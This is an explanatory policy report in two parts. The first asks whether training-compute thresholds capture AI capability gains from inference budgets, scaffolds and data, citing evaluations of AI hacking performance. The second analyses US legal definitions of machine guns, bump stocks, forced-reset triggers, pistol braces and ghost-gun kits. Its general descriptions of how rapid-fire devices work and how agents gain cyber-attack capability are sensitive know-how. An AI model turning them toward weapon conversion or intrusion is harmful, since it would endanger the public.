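Multiplying gains together doesn't work either, because two enhancements may correct the same mistakes. A calculator and majority voting, for example, both correct arithmetic errors. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gains when Google fine-tuned a model on scientific papers and then added majority voting. Voting raised the estimated gain from 5 to 6 on a test of school mathematics, a factor of 1.2, and from 67 to 2,400 on university course problems, a factor of about 36. A later write-up, *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, concluded that existing data weren't enough to determine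 how well enhancements combine and that finding out would require experiments.

The evidence for large gains from assets is weak for a similar reason. Goemans and colleagues cite Davidson and colleagues for the claim that specialised data can be worth a thousandfold increase in training compute. The closest figures in that study come from the same fine-tuning on scientific papers, which are not restricted material. Davidson and colleagues also thought some of those estimates were implausibly high. Governments may well get large gains from classified data, but nobody has published a measurement.

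A rougher conversion exists for inference compute alone. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay from a research organisation, uses this rule of thumb, with everything in factors of ten:

effective training compute = training compute + 0.7 × extra inference compute

By this rule, the model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP would need about 56 times its normal inference compute to perform like one trained with 10^26 FLOP. The 0.7 is a guess, and values from 0.5 to 1 give multiples between about 17 and nearly 280. According to the essay, many methods eventually stop helping, however much compute the user adds.

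### More running time

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has run the most systematic experiments on running time. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same simple scaffold. They let each model use between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, far more than most evaluators allow, and submit up to 999 answers.

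Using the larger budget instead of the usual one added about 12 percentage points on both FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge across many fields. It added 1.3 points on TerminalBench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro, both software tests, and almost nothing on HealthBench, a medical test. The two large gains are averages of results that varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

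The gains in software are small partly because evaluators already give models millions of tokens on those tests. Increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised software scores by about 25 percent, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. By contrast, HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, and models still stopped improving within it.

Allowing several submissions raised scores on all five tests, by 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the scaffold gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right and 9 points when it didn't. These scores give credit if any submission is correct, so they overstate the model's usefulness to someone who can't recognise the right answer. This is less of a problem for an attacker, who can see whether a break-in worked.

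Some of the largest gains are in hacking. AISI measures a model's time horizon, defined here as the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes 80 percent of the time. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the leading models' time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI also tests models on a simulated network attack that would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

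AISI explains this by observing that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time the task would take a person, from thousands for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. A tight token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI has tested this only on hacking and software tasks, and individual tasks vary a good deal around the trend.

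A larger budget doesn't help with every kind of security work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, with BOTS, a test in which agents investigate past attacks. Success on Cybench rose with the budget. On BOTS, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, outscored agents built on DeepSeek's models while using roughly a tenth as many tokens.

Extra running time can also make a small model perform as well as a much larger one. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025) combines many attempts with repeated revision. The model first writes 16 solutions to a problem. The scaffold then shows the model four of them, picked at random, and prompts it to write a better one. It does this 16 times to produce a new set. After ten sets, it picks one of the last 16 solutions at random as the answer. The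 method uses no verifier or stronger model and leaves the model's parameters unchanged, but it generates about 160 solutions instead of one.

They applied this to Qwen3-4B, a Chinese open-weight model with only 4 billion parameters. Its score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 43.9 to 73.2 percent. It matched DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting, and beat them on some tests. A majority vote over the same number of attempts reached 68.3 percent on AIME, so most of the gain there didn't require the full method. On a harder competition, the vote scored 35.0 percent and the full method 47.6 percent. On SuperGPQA, which depends more on recalling facts, the method added less than 6 points.

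DeepSeek's comparison with Google's Gemini 3 Pro shows a similar pattern. A variant called DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which DeepSeek allowed to reason at greater length, beat Gemini on four mathematics tests while using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Goemans and colleagues cite this as a case of inference making up for a weaker model, but the results only partly support that reading. Gemini stayed ahead by about 6 points on graduate-level science questions and 7 on Humanity's Last Exam, although Speciale used about twice as many tokens there too. Speciale is also a separately trained variant of V3.2, so the comparison mixes the effects of longer reasoning and different training.

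### A different scaffold

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, provides an unusually clean comparison of two scaffolds on one model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup, which carries forward only the notes the model decides to keep. It scored 99.9 percent with a setup that is adapted to OpenAI's models, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

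The adapted setup also cost less for GPT-6 Astra, $19,000 compared with $26,000, so higher inference spending can't explain the difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same two changes in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far in crediting the score to the harness, another word for scaffold. The adapted setup lets the model keep its own reasoning, and one could equally say that the standard setup takes that ability away. Either way, both results come from the same model, with the same compute count.

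Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a more general test with a plan published in advance. The test compared three scaffolds on five models, using questions that call for web research, reading files and running code. One scaffold was plain ReAct, one had the model write a full plan before acting, and one divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 points, but that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by only 6.

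The 28-point figure leaves out attempts that failed because of a software fault. Counting those attempts as wrong answers, which penalised the more elaborate scaffolds, reduces it to 14 points. ReAct also had different tools from the other two, so the result combines the effects of tools and structure. This makes the result harder to interpret, but both are add-ons that a compute count leaves out.

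METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found much less benefit. Its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's general-purpose scaffolds with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which each company built for its own models. When METR resampled the results, Claude Code beat METR's ReAct scaffold for Claude Opus 4.5 in 50.7 percent of samples, about what chance would give. Codex beat METR's scaffold for GPT-5 in only 14.5 percent of samples. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result.

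*AgencyBench* (2026), by contrast, found a 20.5 percent improvement for the same Opus model in Anthropic's own framework, but the result comes from only ten scenarios. The two results may be compatible. METR's scaffolds were already good, and its tasks ran without a human user, whereas the commercial products are designed for a user who checks in. An elaborate scaffold may add little to a decent simple one, even though a poor scaffold can greatly reduce a model's performance.

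Scaffolds can also change which problems a model solves. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five scaffolds, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 300 software faults. The best scaffold fixed 147 faults, and the five between them fixed 184. Some of that difference is probably luck, since five runs of one scaffold would also have fixed a few more faults than a single run. Still, a test with only one scaffold can easily miss something the model can do.

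### Does the base model still set the limit?

The main objection is that an add-on can only bring out abilities the model already has. Goemans and colleagues accept that many of the best-known demonstrations, including Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier.

There is good evidence that these gains have a limit. In Venkatraman and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose towards, but not above, the share of problems that at least one solution in the set had got right. If a model never solves a problem, choosing among its attempts can't help. DeepSeek attributes its model's narrower knowledge to less training compute, and longer reasoning didn't close that gap. In AISI's simulated network attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress early even with a budget of 100 million tokens, while the newer Claude Mythos Preview got most of the way through.

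The limit is less strict for tools and special data, because they add information the model lacks. A model that can't recall a fact can look it up. It still has to choose suitable search terms and recognise a useful answer, so a weak model gains less from a search engine than a strong one does.

A related objection is that new models can already do what older ones needed scaffolds for. Figures in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent software, seem to support this. On a standard test of repairing software, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6 and 53.6 percent, depending on the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8 and 77.6 percent with the two scaffolds listed, the simpler of which was only about 100 lines of code.

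That narrowing may partly reflect the test, since scores have less room to differ as they approach the maximum. The gains persist on harder tasks. Starace found that Opus, the strongest of the Anthropic models tested, gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions, despite having predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. AISI finds that newer models benefit more from a large token budget than older ones. These results suggest that models absorb simple enhancements and then become good enough to use more complicated ones, a pattern Goemans and colleagues also expect.

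A compute threshold still wouldn't capture the gains from an add-on if developers trained them into the model. In a 2025 article written with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which made step-by-step reasoning part of the model rather than a prompting technique. o1 scored 77 percent on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o, its probable starting point. Epoch AI guesses that the added training took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. A developer's tests of the model can now detect the ability, but the compute count hardly changed.

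Epoch AI still thinks training compute can work as a first filter, because it expects new frontier abilities to keep appearing where developers spend the most. The ceiling objection supports that view. If the law's only purpose is to find the most capable systems, the base model is a sensible place to start.

### Who can reach a given level

Goemans and colleagues reply that the ceiling isn't the only thing that matters, because add-ons to widely available models can let more people reach a dangerous level of ability, even if the best systems stay ahead. This point is more relevant to a law meant to track who has a certain ability. A hacking skill that leading developers tested and put safeguards around last year is a different problem once anyone can get it from an open-weight model and a published scaffold.

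Models below the thresholds can already be highly capable before anyone adds tools or agent software. Caparelli Piochi estimates in *The Inference Gap* that DeepSeek-R1 took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly a third of the EU's threshold. The model matched the reported performance of o1, and anyone can download it.

The Forethought essay reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about open-weight models. If high performance requires a lot of inference, each user has to pay for it, so a downloaded model is less useful and less dangerous than one that has the same ability from training its developer already paid for. This is true for someone running a model at large scale, such as a company with millions of customers.

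It is much less reassuring about a single job. A 50-million-token hacking attempt with the 6 × 10^24 FLOP model would take about 10^19 FLOP, or roughly seven hours on one H100 chip at the 40 percent of peak speed assumed earlier for training. Chips usually work less efficiently when generating text, and a model with 100 billion parameters normally needs several of them to fit in memory. Even so, a person could rent enough hardware for a few days, whereas training the same model took 10,000 chips for more than two weeks.

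Skill is also a barrier, though a lower one than it used to be. People without the expertise to invent a good scaffold can copy one, and the 100-line program in the survey of agent software did nearly as well as a far more elaborate one. The reply is weaker on actual harm. Goemans and colleagues' main example of misuse is a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex hacking system around Claude Code in late 2025, but that group had ample resources and used a leading commercial model. Nobody has yet measured how many people could do something comparable with a weaker open-weight model. AISI expects more users to be able to afford large token budgets as prices fall, which would happen even if nobody trained another model.

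## Why did bump stocks escape the definition of a machine gun?

A bump stock is an accessory that lets a semiautomatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. It escaped the legal definition because Congress defined machine guns by how the trigger works, not by how fast they fire, and a bump stock doesn't change the trigger mechanism.

The National Firearms Act of 1934 defines a machine gun as a weapon that "automatically" fires two or more shots "by a single function of the trigger", without the shooter reloading by hand. The definition, now in 26 U.S.C. § 5845(b), also covers certain parts for converting other guns. Since 1986, federal law has banned civilians from having any machine gun that wasn't already registered that May. If an accessory turns a rifle into a machine gun, the owner can therefore face up to ten years in prison for a first offence.

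The original Act covered weapons that fired more than one shot "automatically or semiautomatically" by a single function of the trigger. Congress narrowed the definition in 1968 by removing "or semiautomatically", according to *Damien Guedes v. ATF*, a 2022 decision on bump stocks by the federal appeals court in Washington.

### How a bump stock works

A semiautomatic rifle loads each new cartridge by itself, but the shooter has to pull the trigger for every shot. The trigger must move forward and reset between shots. A machine gun such as the army's M16 has an extra internal part that keeps it firing for as long as the shooter holds the trigger back.

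Some shooters speed up a semiautomatic rifle by bump firing. They keep the trigger finger still and let the recoil push the rifle backwards, which pulls the trigger away from the finger and resets it. The other hand pushes the rifle forward, the trigger bumps into the finger, and the next shot fires. Without an accessory, this is difficult and inaccurate. A bump stock replaces the part of the rifle that rests against the shoulder with a housing in which the rest of the gun can slide, and it has a ledge that holds the finger in place. The shooter pushes forward steadily, and the recoil from each shot resets the trigger for the next.

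A bump stock greatly increases a rifle's rate of fire. In the Supreme Court case *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the dissenting justices wrote that an ordinary shooter with an AR-15, a common semiautomatic rifle, fires about 60 rounds a minute and a professional up to 180. With a bump stock, the rifle fires 400 to 800 rounds a minute. An M16 fires 700 to 950.

### The regulator changes its mind

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) decides how the definition applies to new products, and makers can submit a device for classification before selling it. The makers of the Akins Accelerator, an early bump stock, submitted theirs in 2002, according to the trade magazine Small Arms Review. Its internal spring pushed the rifle forward after each shot so that the shooter didn't have to.

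The ATF initially approved the Akins stock because it understood a "single function of the trigger" as a single movement of the trigger, and the trigger of a rifle in an Akins stock moved for every shot. In 2006 the agency decided that the phrase meant a single pull by the shooter and reclassified the device as a machine gun. A federal appeals court upheld the new classification in 2009.

Makers responded by leaving out the spring. According to the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, the ATF approved these versions because the shooter had to push the rifle forward by hand, so it didn't fire "automatically". The agency reached this conclusion more than ten times under several administrations, most recently in April 2017.

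In October 2017 a gunman in a Las Vegas hotel room fired on a music festival using rifles with bump stocks, killing 58 people and wounding more than 500. Within days, members of Congress introduced bills to ban devices that speed up semiautomatic fire, but none passed. In February 2018 President Trump told the Justice Department to propose a regulation banning bump stocks, and the ATF issued the final rule, *Bump-Stock-Type Devices* (2018), that December. Owners who did not destroy their bump stocks or hand them in within 90 days faced prosecution.

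The rule added two sentences to the agency's definition of a machine gun. One defined a "single function of the trigger" as "a single pull of the trigger and analogous motions". The other named bump stocks and described them as devices that harness recoil so that "the trigger resets and continues firing" without further manipulation by the shooter. With that description, the agency conceded that the trigger resets between shots, the point on which the government later lost.

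Senator Dianne Feinstein, who wanted bump stocks banned, warned in March 2018 that the proposed rule rested on a "dubious analysis" and that only legislation would suffice. She predicted that gun makers could easily attack the rule in court.

### Garland v. Cargill

Michael Cargill surrendered two bump stocks under protest and sued. By the time his case reached the Supreme Court, the federal appeals courts had split on whether bump stocks were machine guns. In June 2024 the justices ruled six to three that the ATF had exceeded its authority.

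Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, used a dictionary from the period to define the "function" of a thing as the way it acts to fulfil its purpose. A trigger's purpose is to set the firing mechanism in motion, so on an ordinary rifle a "function of the trigger" is the physical movement of the trigger that fires a shot. The opinion illustrates that movement with six diagrams of an AR-15. The rifle can't fire again until the trigger has moved forward and reset, and a bump stock doesn't change this. It only shortens the time between functions of the trigger, and Thomas compared it to a shooter with a very fast finger.

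The majority also thought the government's position contradicted itself. If one pull and a steady forward push counted as a single function, a rifle without a bump stock would be a machine gun too, because a skilled shooter can bump fire it in the same way. But the government agreed that such a rifle was not a machine gun.

Thomas's second reason was that the rifle wouldn't fire the shots "automatically" even if they all came from one function of the trigger, because the shooter also has to keep the right amount of pressure on the front grip. He compared this to the Ithaca Model 37, a shotgun that fires repeatedly if the user holds the trigger down and works the pump by hand. The ATF accepted that the Model 37 doesn't fire automatically.

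Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, read the same words, "a single function of the trigger", to mean a single act by the shooter that starts the gun firing. Someone with an M16 pulls the trigger once and keeps pressing backwards on it, while someone with a bump stock pulls it once and keeps pressing forwards on the gun. She saw no difference that would matter to an ordinary reader, and so considered a rifle with a bump stock a machine gun.

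She also had historical evidence. The president of the National Rifle Association proposed the phrase to Congress in 1934 and used "a single pull of the trigger" to mean the same thing. The House and Senate reports on the bill also referred to a single pull. When the justices asked Cargill's lawyer for evidence that people in 1934 understood the phrase to mean the gun's internal mechanics, he couldn't name any.

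Sotomayor also argued that the majority's reading made the law easy to evade, because a buyer who can't have an M16 can get nearly the same rate of fire from an accessory. Courts have long avoided readings that let people get round a law easily, a principle known as the presumption against ineffectiveness. She quoted a retailer that advertised bump stocks as "the closest you can get to full auto and still be legal".

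Thomas replied that the presumption applies only when a reading would make a law useless, and that the ban still covered every traditional machine gun. Congress could have defined machine guns by their rate of fire, as some states have since done for rapid-fire devices, but it defined them by how the trigger works.

Justice Samuel Alito joined the majority and wrote a short concurrence. He had little doubt that the Congress that wrote the definition would have seen no material difference between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock. He wrote that the Las Vegas shooting strengthened the case for amending the law but did not change its meaning, so the remedy was for Congress to amend it.

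### Testing the two readings

In the guns that Congress had in mind in 1934, one pull of the finger moves the trigger once, so it makes no difference whether the statute refers to the shooter's action or the trigger's movement. With later devices such as bump stocks, the trigger can move many times after one pull, so the two readings lead to different results. The drafters left nothing to show which reading they would have chosen.

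| Device | Does the trigger reset for each shot? | What the shooter does to keep firing | Majority's reading | Dissent's reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M16 in automatic mode | No | Holds the trigger back | Machine gun | Machine gun |
| Ordinary semiautomatic rifle | Yes | Pulls the trigger again | Not a machine gun | Not a machine gun |
| The same rifle, bump fired by hand | Yes | Pushes forward and controls the recoil | Not a machine gun | Not a machine gun, because the shooter does too much |
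| Spring-free bump stock | Yes | Pushes forward | Not a machine gun | Machine gun |
| Spring-driven bump stock, such as the Akins | Yes | Keeps the finger in place | Undecided, but probably not a machine gun | Machine gun |
| Forced-reset trigger | Yes | Holds the trigger back | Undecided, but probably not a machine gun | Machine gun |
| Motor that works the trigger | Yes | Holds a switch | Depends on whether the switch counts as the trigger | Machine gun |

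The majority has the better grammatical argument, because "function of the trigger" most naturally refers to what the trigger does. Sotomayor says Congress chose "function" instead of "pull" because some machine guns had buttons that the shooter pushed. Cargill's lawyer accepted that explanation, but it fits the majority's reading equally well.

The testimony from 1934 helps her less than it seems to. The same witness said that with a pistol the shooter must "release the trigger and pull it again" to fire a second shot. On a rifle with a bump stock, the trigger does move away from the finger and back. Whether this counts as releasing and pulling depends on whether it matters that the gun moves while the finger stays still, which is the original point of dispute.

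Sotomayor has an answer to the charge of inconsistency. She would say that bump firing by hand isn't automatic because it takes strength and skill, whereas a bump stock takes over most of that work. But this makes the line a matter of degree, so a maker would have to guess how much effort a device could save before the gun became a machine gun, and would commit a felony by guessing wrong. Under the majority's first reason, an engineer can settle most cases by checking whether the trigger resets.

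The majority's second reason is weaker. An M16 also stops firing when the shooter stops pressing the trigger, so the need for continuous effort can't by itself make a gun non-automatic. Thomas therefore has to distinguish pressure on the trigger from pressure on the grip. The text gives him some support because it mentions only the trigger, but the distinction has little to do with how automatic the gun is. If Congress had kept "or semiautomatically" in 1968, the second reason would have failed, but the first would not have been affected.

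The majority's reading of the statute is the better one, but the question was closer than Alito suggested when he wrote that there was "simply no other way to read the statutory language". Appeals courts had read it to cover bump stocks, and most of the judges on the court below had agreed only that it was ambiguous. They ruled for Cargill because courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

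The majority's reading also has a drawback, because it supports a good argument that any device that works the trigger separately for each shot is legal, however little the shooter has to do. Sotomayor listed several such devices that the ATF had classified as machine guns. One owner had fixed a motorised fishing reel to his rifle so that it worked the trigger when he held a switch, and an appeals court ruled against him in 2003. Another device was a glove with a piston that pulled the trigger repeatedly. Courts could still find these illegal by treating the switch as the real trigger, since the majority's definition of a trigger is broad enough. They would have more difficulty with a device that has only one trigger, which the shooter holds.

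### Bump stocks since the ruling

The ATF took almost two years to update its regulations. Its final rule in the Federal Register (2026), effective on 6 May, deleted the two sentences added in 2018. The agency estimated that manufacturers would now make at least 62,000 bump stocks a year and sell them for about $330 each, for about $20 million in annual sales. Owners had handed in only about 965 for disposal after the ban. Others may have destroyed theirs at home, as the 2018 rule allowed, but the small number suggests that many kept them.

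The legal position of spring-driven stocks is now uncertain. The 2018 wording covered every "bump-stock-type device", with or without a spring. The Supreme Court said in a footnote that spring-driven stocks were not at issue, and the ATF inserted the word "non-mechanical" when it quoted the holding in its 2026 rule. The agency will rely on the statute and court decisions for spring-driven stocks. But the majority's first reason applies to any stock in which the trigger resets, and it is close to the view the ATF held when it approved the Akins in 2002. A maker who revived the Akins today would have a reasonable chance of winning in court.

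Congress hasn't changed the definition, and the ATF's 2026 rule still quotes the wording that the justices interpreted. Bills to ban bump stocks stalled in 2021 and 2023, and a Republican senator blocked an attempt to pass a ban by unanimous consent a few days after the ruling.

Alito suggested that Congress might have acted already if the ATF had kept to its earlier interpretation. This is plausible, because the promise of a regulation gave legislators a reason to stop work on a bill when public pressure was highest. The regulation has now been gone for more than two years, and Congress still hasn't acted. That doesn't prove Alito wrong, since the pressure had faded by 2024, but it does make "Congress can amend the law" a less useful answer than it sounds.

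### Forced-reset triggers

A forced-reset trigger raises the same legal problem with less work for the shooter. After each shot, the mechanism resets the trigger by pushing it forward against the shooter's finger. If the shooter keeps pulling, the trigger moves back and the gun fires again as soon as the next round is ready.

The best-known model is the FRT-15, made by Rare Breed Triggers. The ATF classified it as a machine gun in July 2021 and ordered the company to stop selling it, but the company refused. A federal court in New York found in *United States v. Rare Breed Triggers LLC* (2023) that the company had sold about 100,000 of them by September 2023 and taken in $39 million in under two years. A gun fitted with one shoots 600 to 840 rounds a minute in continuous fire.

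Both sides in that case agreed on how the device worked and disagreed only about whether it was legally a machine gun. The court thought it probably was, because the shooter pulls the trigger once, keeps pulling and does nothing else. It ordered Rare Breed to stop selling the triggers while the case continued. The government had sued under a law against fraud, and the court also found that the company had falsely told customers the product was "absolutely" legal.

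The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas came to the opposite conclusion about the same product in *National Association for Gun Rights v. Garland* (2024). Judge Reed O'Connor issued a preliminary injunction against the ATF in October 2023, a month after the New York decision, and gave final judgment against the agency in July 2024. He wrote that the trigger must reset after each round and then "separately function" to fire the next one, so every shot has its own function of the trigger. The government used the same expert witness in both courts. Rare Breed, the defendant in New York, benefited from the Texas ruling as a member of the association.

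Bloomberg Law's *Rule Expanding ‘Machinegun’ Definition Struck by Texas Judge* (2024) reports that O'Connor said his final ruling followed from the bump stock decision. It does follow from the majority's first reason, that the trigger resets between shots. The second reason, that the shooter must apply separate pressure to a grip, hardly helps the makers of forced-reset triggers. Their shooter just holds the trigger back, which Thomas described as the normal way to fire a machine gun. The case for these triggers therefore depends almost entirely on the reset. Cargill's own lawyer had told the Supreme Court that they belonged among the "harder cases".

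The New York court ruled before the Supreme Court did, and an appeals court might well have overturned its decision, but the case was settled before any appeals court ruled. On 16 May 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) announced a settlement that ended the New York and Texas cases and a third in Utah. The government agreed to return triggers that it had seized or owners had surrendered, and not to treat them as machine guns. Rare Breed agreed not to design forced-reset triggers for pistols, and to enforce its patents against copies that could threaten public safety. The Jersey Vindicator, a New Jersey news site, cites a Washington Post report that the ATF's own chief counsel opposed allowing the triggers.

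The promise about pistols also has a gap. It covers only handguns whose magazine loads into the grip held by the trigger hand, according to *Rare Breed AK-47 and MP5 Forced Reset Triggers in Production*, a page from the gun-control campaign Smoking Gun. Pistols based on the AR-15 and the AK-47 take their magazines in front of the grip, so the company may still make triggers for them. The negotiators had again based a limit on the position of a part, even though the agreement was meant to deal with a product that had got round a limit of that kind.

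The government's promise also covers only the FRT-15 and one similar model, according to the ATF's *Rare Breed Triggers’ FRT-15s and Wide-Open Triggers (WOTs) Return* (2026). Parts that convert a gun to true automatic fire remain illegal, and so do forced-reset triggers in states that ban them. Sales have resumed in other states. But a settlement sets no precedent, so whether the federal definition covers these triggers is still an open question in most of the country.

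### Pistol braces

Pistol braces involve a different part of the Act, which restricts rifles with barrels shorter than 16 inches, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). A rifle is a weapon that its maker designs and intends for firing from the shoulder, so a pistol does not count as one even if its barrel is very short.

A stabilising brace attaches to the back of a heavy pistol and straps to the shooter's forearm to help with firing one-handed. Many braces also fit comfortably against the shoulder, and a pistol used that way is hard to tell from a short rifle. Everyone agreed on what bump stocks did and argued about the wording of the definition. The main difficulty with braces was factual, because a brace has two uses and the definition depends partly on which one the maker intended.

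The ATF tried to settle the matter in January 2023 with a list of factors. Examiners would first consider whether the brace had enough surface area to fire the weapon from the shoulder. They would then look at the weapon's weight and length, the distance from the trigger to the rear of the brace, the type of sights, how the maker advertised the product and how people generally used it. The agency expected most braced pistols to count as short-barrelled rifles under this test, and its guidance gave owners until 31 May 2023 to apply for registration.

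This was a serious attempt to judge the product by more than its label. But the last two factors made a gun's legal status depend on things its owner couldn't see or control. An owner might become a felon because of an advertisement they had never read, or because strangers had posted videos of themselves firing the same kind of pistol from the shoulder.

In *Mock v. Garland* (2023), the Firearms Policy Coalition, two gun owners and a brace manufacturer challenged the rule in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas. The case also came before Judge O'Connor, who gave them a preliminary injunction in October 2023 and struck down the whole rule nationwide in June 2024. He found that the final rule was arbitrary and was not a logical outgrowth of the proposal the public had commented on. The ATF had first proposed a worksheet that awarded points for each feature, then replaced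 it with the looser list of factors.

These were faults in how the agency made and justified the rule. O'Connor didn't decide that a braced pistol can never be a rifle, so the ruling is less of an obstacle to regulators than the bump stock decision. In principle the ATF could have written a clearer rule, but in May 2026 it proposed to formally repeal the old one, according to Pew Pew Tactical, a site for gun owners.

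By then the underlying restriction was itself weakening. Congress had removed the tax on short-barrelled rifles, silencers and some other weapons in 2025. In August 2026 another federal judge in Texas ruled that, without the tax, Congress's power to tax could no longer justify making people register these weapons. The ruling protected only the plaintiffs, according to NSSF (2026), the gun industry's trade association. CBS News' *Trump ordered DOJ not to appeal ruling that loosened limits* (2026) reports, citing sources, that President Trump then ordered the Justice Department not to appeal. On 9 October the government stopped enforcing the registration requirements for short-barrelled guns and silencers nationwide, according to The Dispute Index's *Was ATF right to stop enforcing registration requirements for silencers* (2026).

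A brace helped owners avoid registering a short-barrelled rifle. The federal government no longer requires that registration, so owners have much less reason to buy a brace. The ban on machine guns is in a separate law and remains in force. The definition of a short-barrelled rifle is still in the Act, and a later administration could try to enforce it again against people whom the Texas injunction doesn't protect.

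## Have gun laws written around parts, kits and effects worked better?

Some American gun laws extend beyond finished weapons with a particular trigger to objects that a buyer could easily turn into a gun, sets of parts that would make one, accessories sold on their own, or any device that makes a rifle fire faster. Regulators have used these laws against products that a definition of finished guns would have missed. In most cases, however, makers and owners have found it hard to tell in advance what the law covers.

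### Parts that a buyer can finish

The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires gun dealers to hold licences, keep sales records and check buyers' backgrounds, and requires manufacturers to put serial numbers on their guns. It defines a firearm as any weapon, "including a starter gun", that fires a projectile using an explosive, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. The definition also covers the weapon's frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism.

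In 1968 few people could make a reliable gun at home. 3D printing and stronger plastics made it much easier, and companies began to sell kits of parts. Some argued that a kit was not a firearm, so they sold kits without serial numbers or background checks. Police asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 of the resulting "ghost guns" in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021, almost always without success.

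In 2022 the ATF issued a rule that applied the Act to kits a buyer could readily complete, and to partly finished frames and receivers. Manufacturers and hobbyists sued before the rule took effect. A federal appeals court agreed that the Act covered no kit, however complete. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), nine months after the bump stock ruling.

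Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion focused on one product, Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit, which contains everything needed to make a semiautomatic pistol. In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit made a working gun from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and YouTube videos. Gorsuch asked whether the kit was a "weapon" and whether a buyer could readily convert it into one that fires.

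On the first question, he relied on how people use words for man-made things. Someone may call a flat-packed purchase a table before assembling it, because its intended function is obvious. A rifle taken apart for cleaning is still a weapon for the same reason. The Act also treats a starter gun as a weapon, even though it is made with a blocked barrel and fires only blanks.

The Court also used the starter gun example to answer the second question. Congress set no time limit for "readily", but its example makes sense only if a starter gun meets the test. An unskilled person with an ordinary power tool can convert one in less than an hour. The kit took 21 minutes and required no more skill, so it met the test as well.

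The ruling on frames is less secure. Polymer80's unfinished frame differs from a working one mainly in some plastic tabs, which a novice can remove in minutes before drilling a few holes. But the clause on frames doesn't mention conversion. Justice Clarence Thomas noted in dissent that a 1938 law covered "any part or parts" of a gun, and that Congress replaced this in 1968 with the narrower "frame or receiver". Gorsuch replied that people also use "frame" for unfinished objects, that the Act's serial-number rules rely on that meaning, and that the ATF had regulated some unfinished frames for decades. The challengers had said they didn't object to that earlier practice, which made it hard for them to argue that the Act covered only finished frames.

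Four justices were in the majority in both this case and the bump stock case: Gorsuch, Brett Kavanaugh, Amy Coney Barrett and Chief Justice John Roberts. The wording of the laws therefore explains the different results better than general sympathy for gun makers or regulators does. Even so, a convertibility clause would not have covered bump stocks. Such a clause depends on how much work it takes to turn a product into a regulated weapon, and on the Court's reading a rifle with a bump stock never becomes one.

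*VanDerStok* was also a narrow decision. The challengers had brought a facial challenge, and both sides accepted that this required showing that the rule conflicted with the Act for every kit and every unfinished frame. One kit and one unfinished frame that the Act clearly covered were therefore enough to defeat them. At some point a kit is too incomplete to be a weapon, but the Supreme Court didn't say where. Gorsuch compared the problem to removing grains from a heap of sand until it is no longer a heap. The Court also left open whether the ATF could take into account the tools, templates and instructions that a seller provides with an unfinished frame. A seller could test these limits by leaving out a part or selling the template separately.

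Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, worried about people who misjudge in good faith whether the law covers a product. The government can punish licensing and serial-number offences only if the seller knew the conduct was unlawful. But for a missed background check, it generally has to prove only that the seller knew the facts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered that a manufacturer in doubt can ask the ATF to classify the product. That is reasonable for a company, but the ATF may later change its classification, as it did with the Akins Accelerator.

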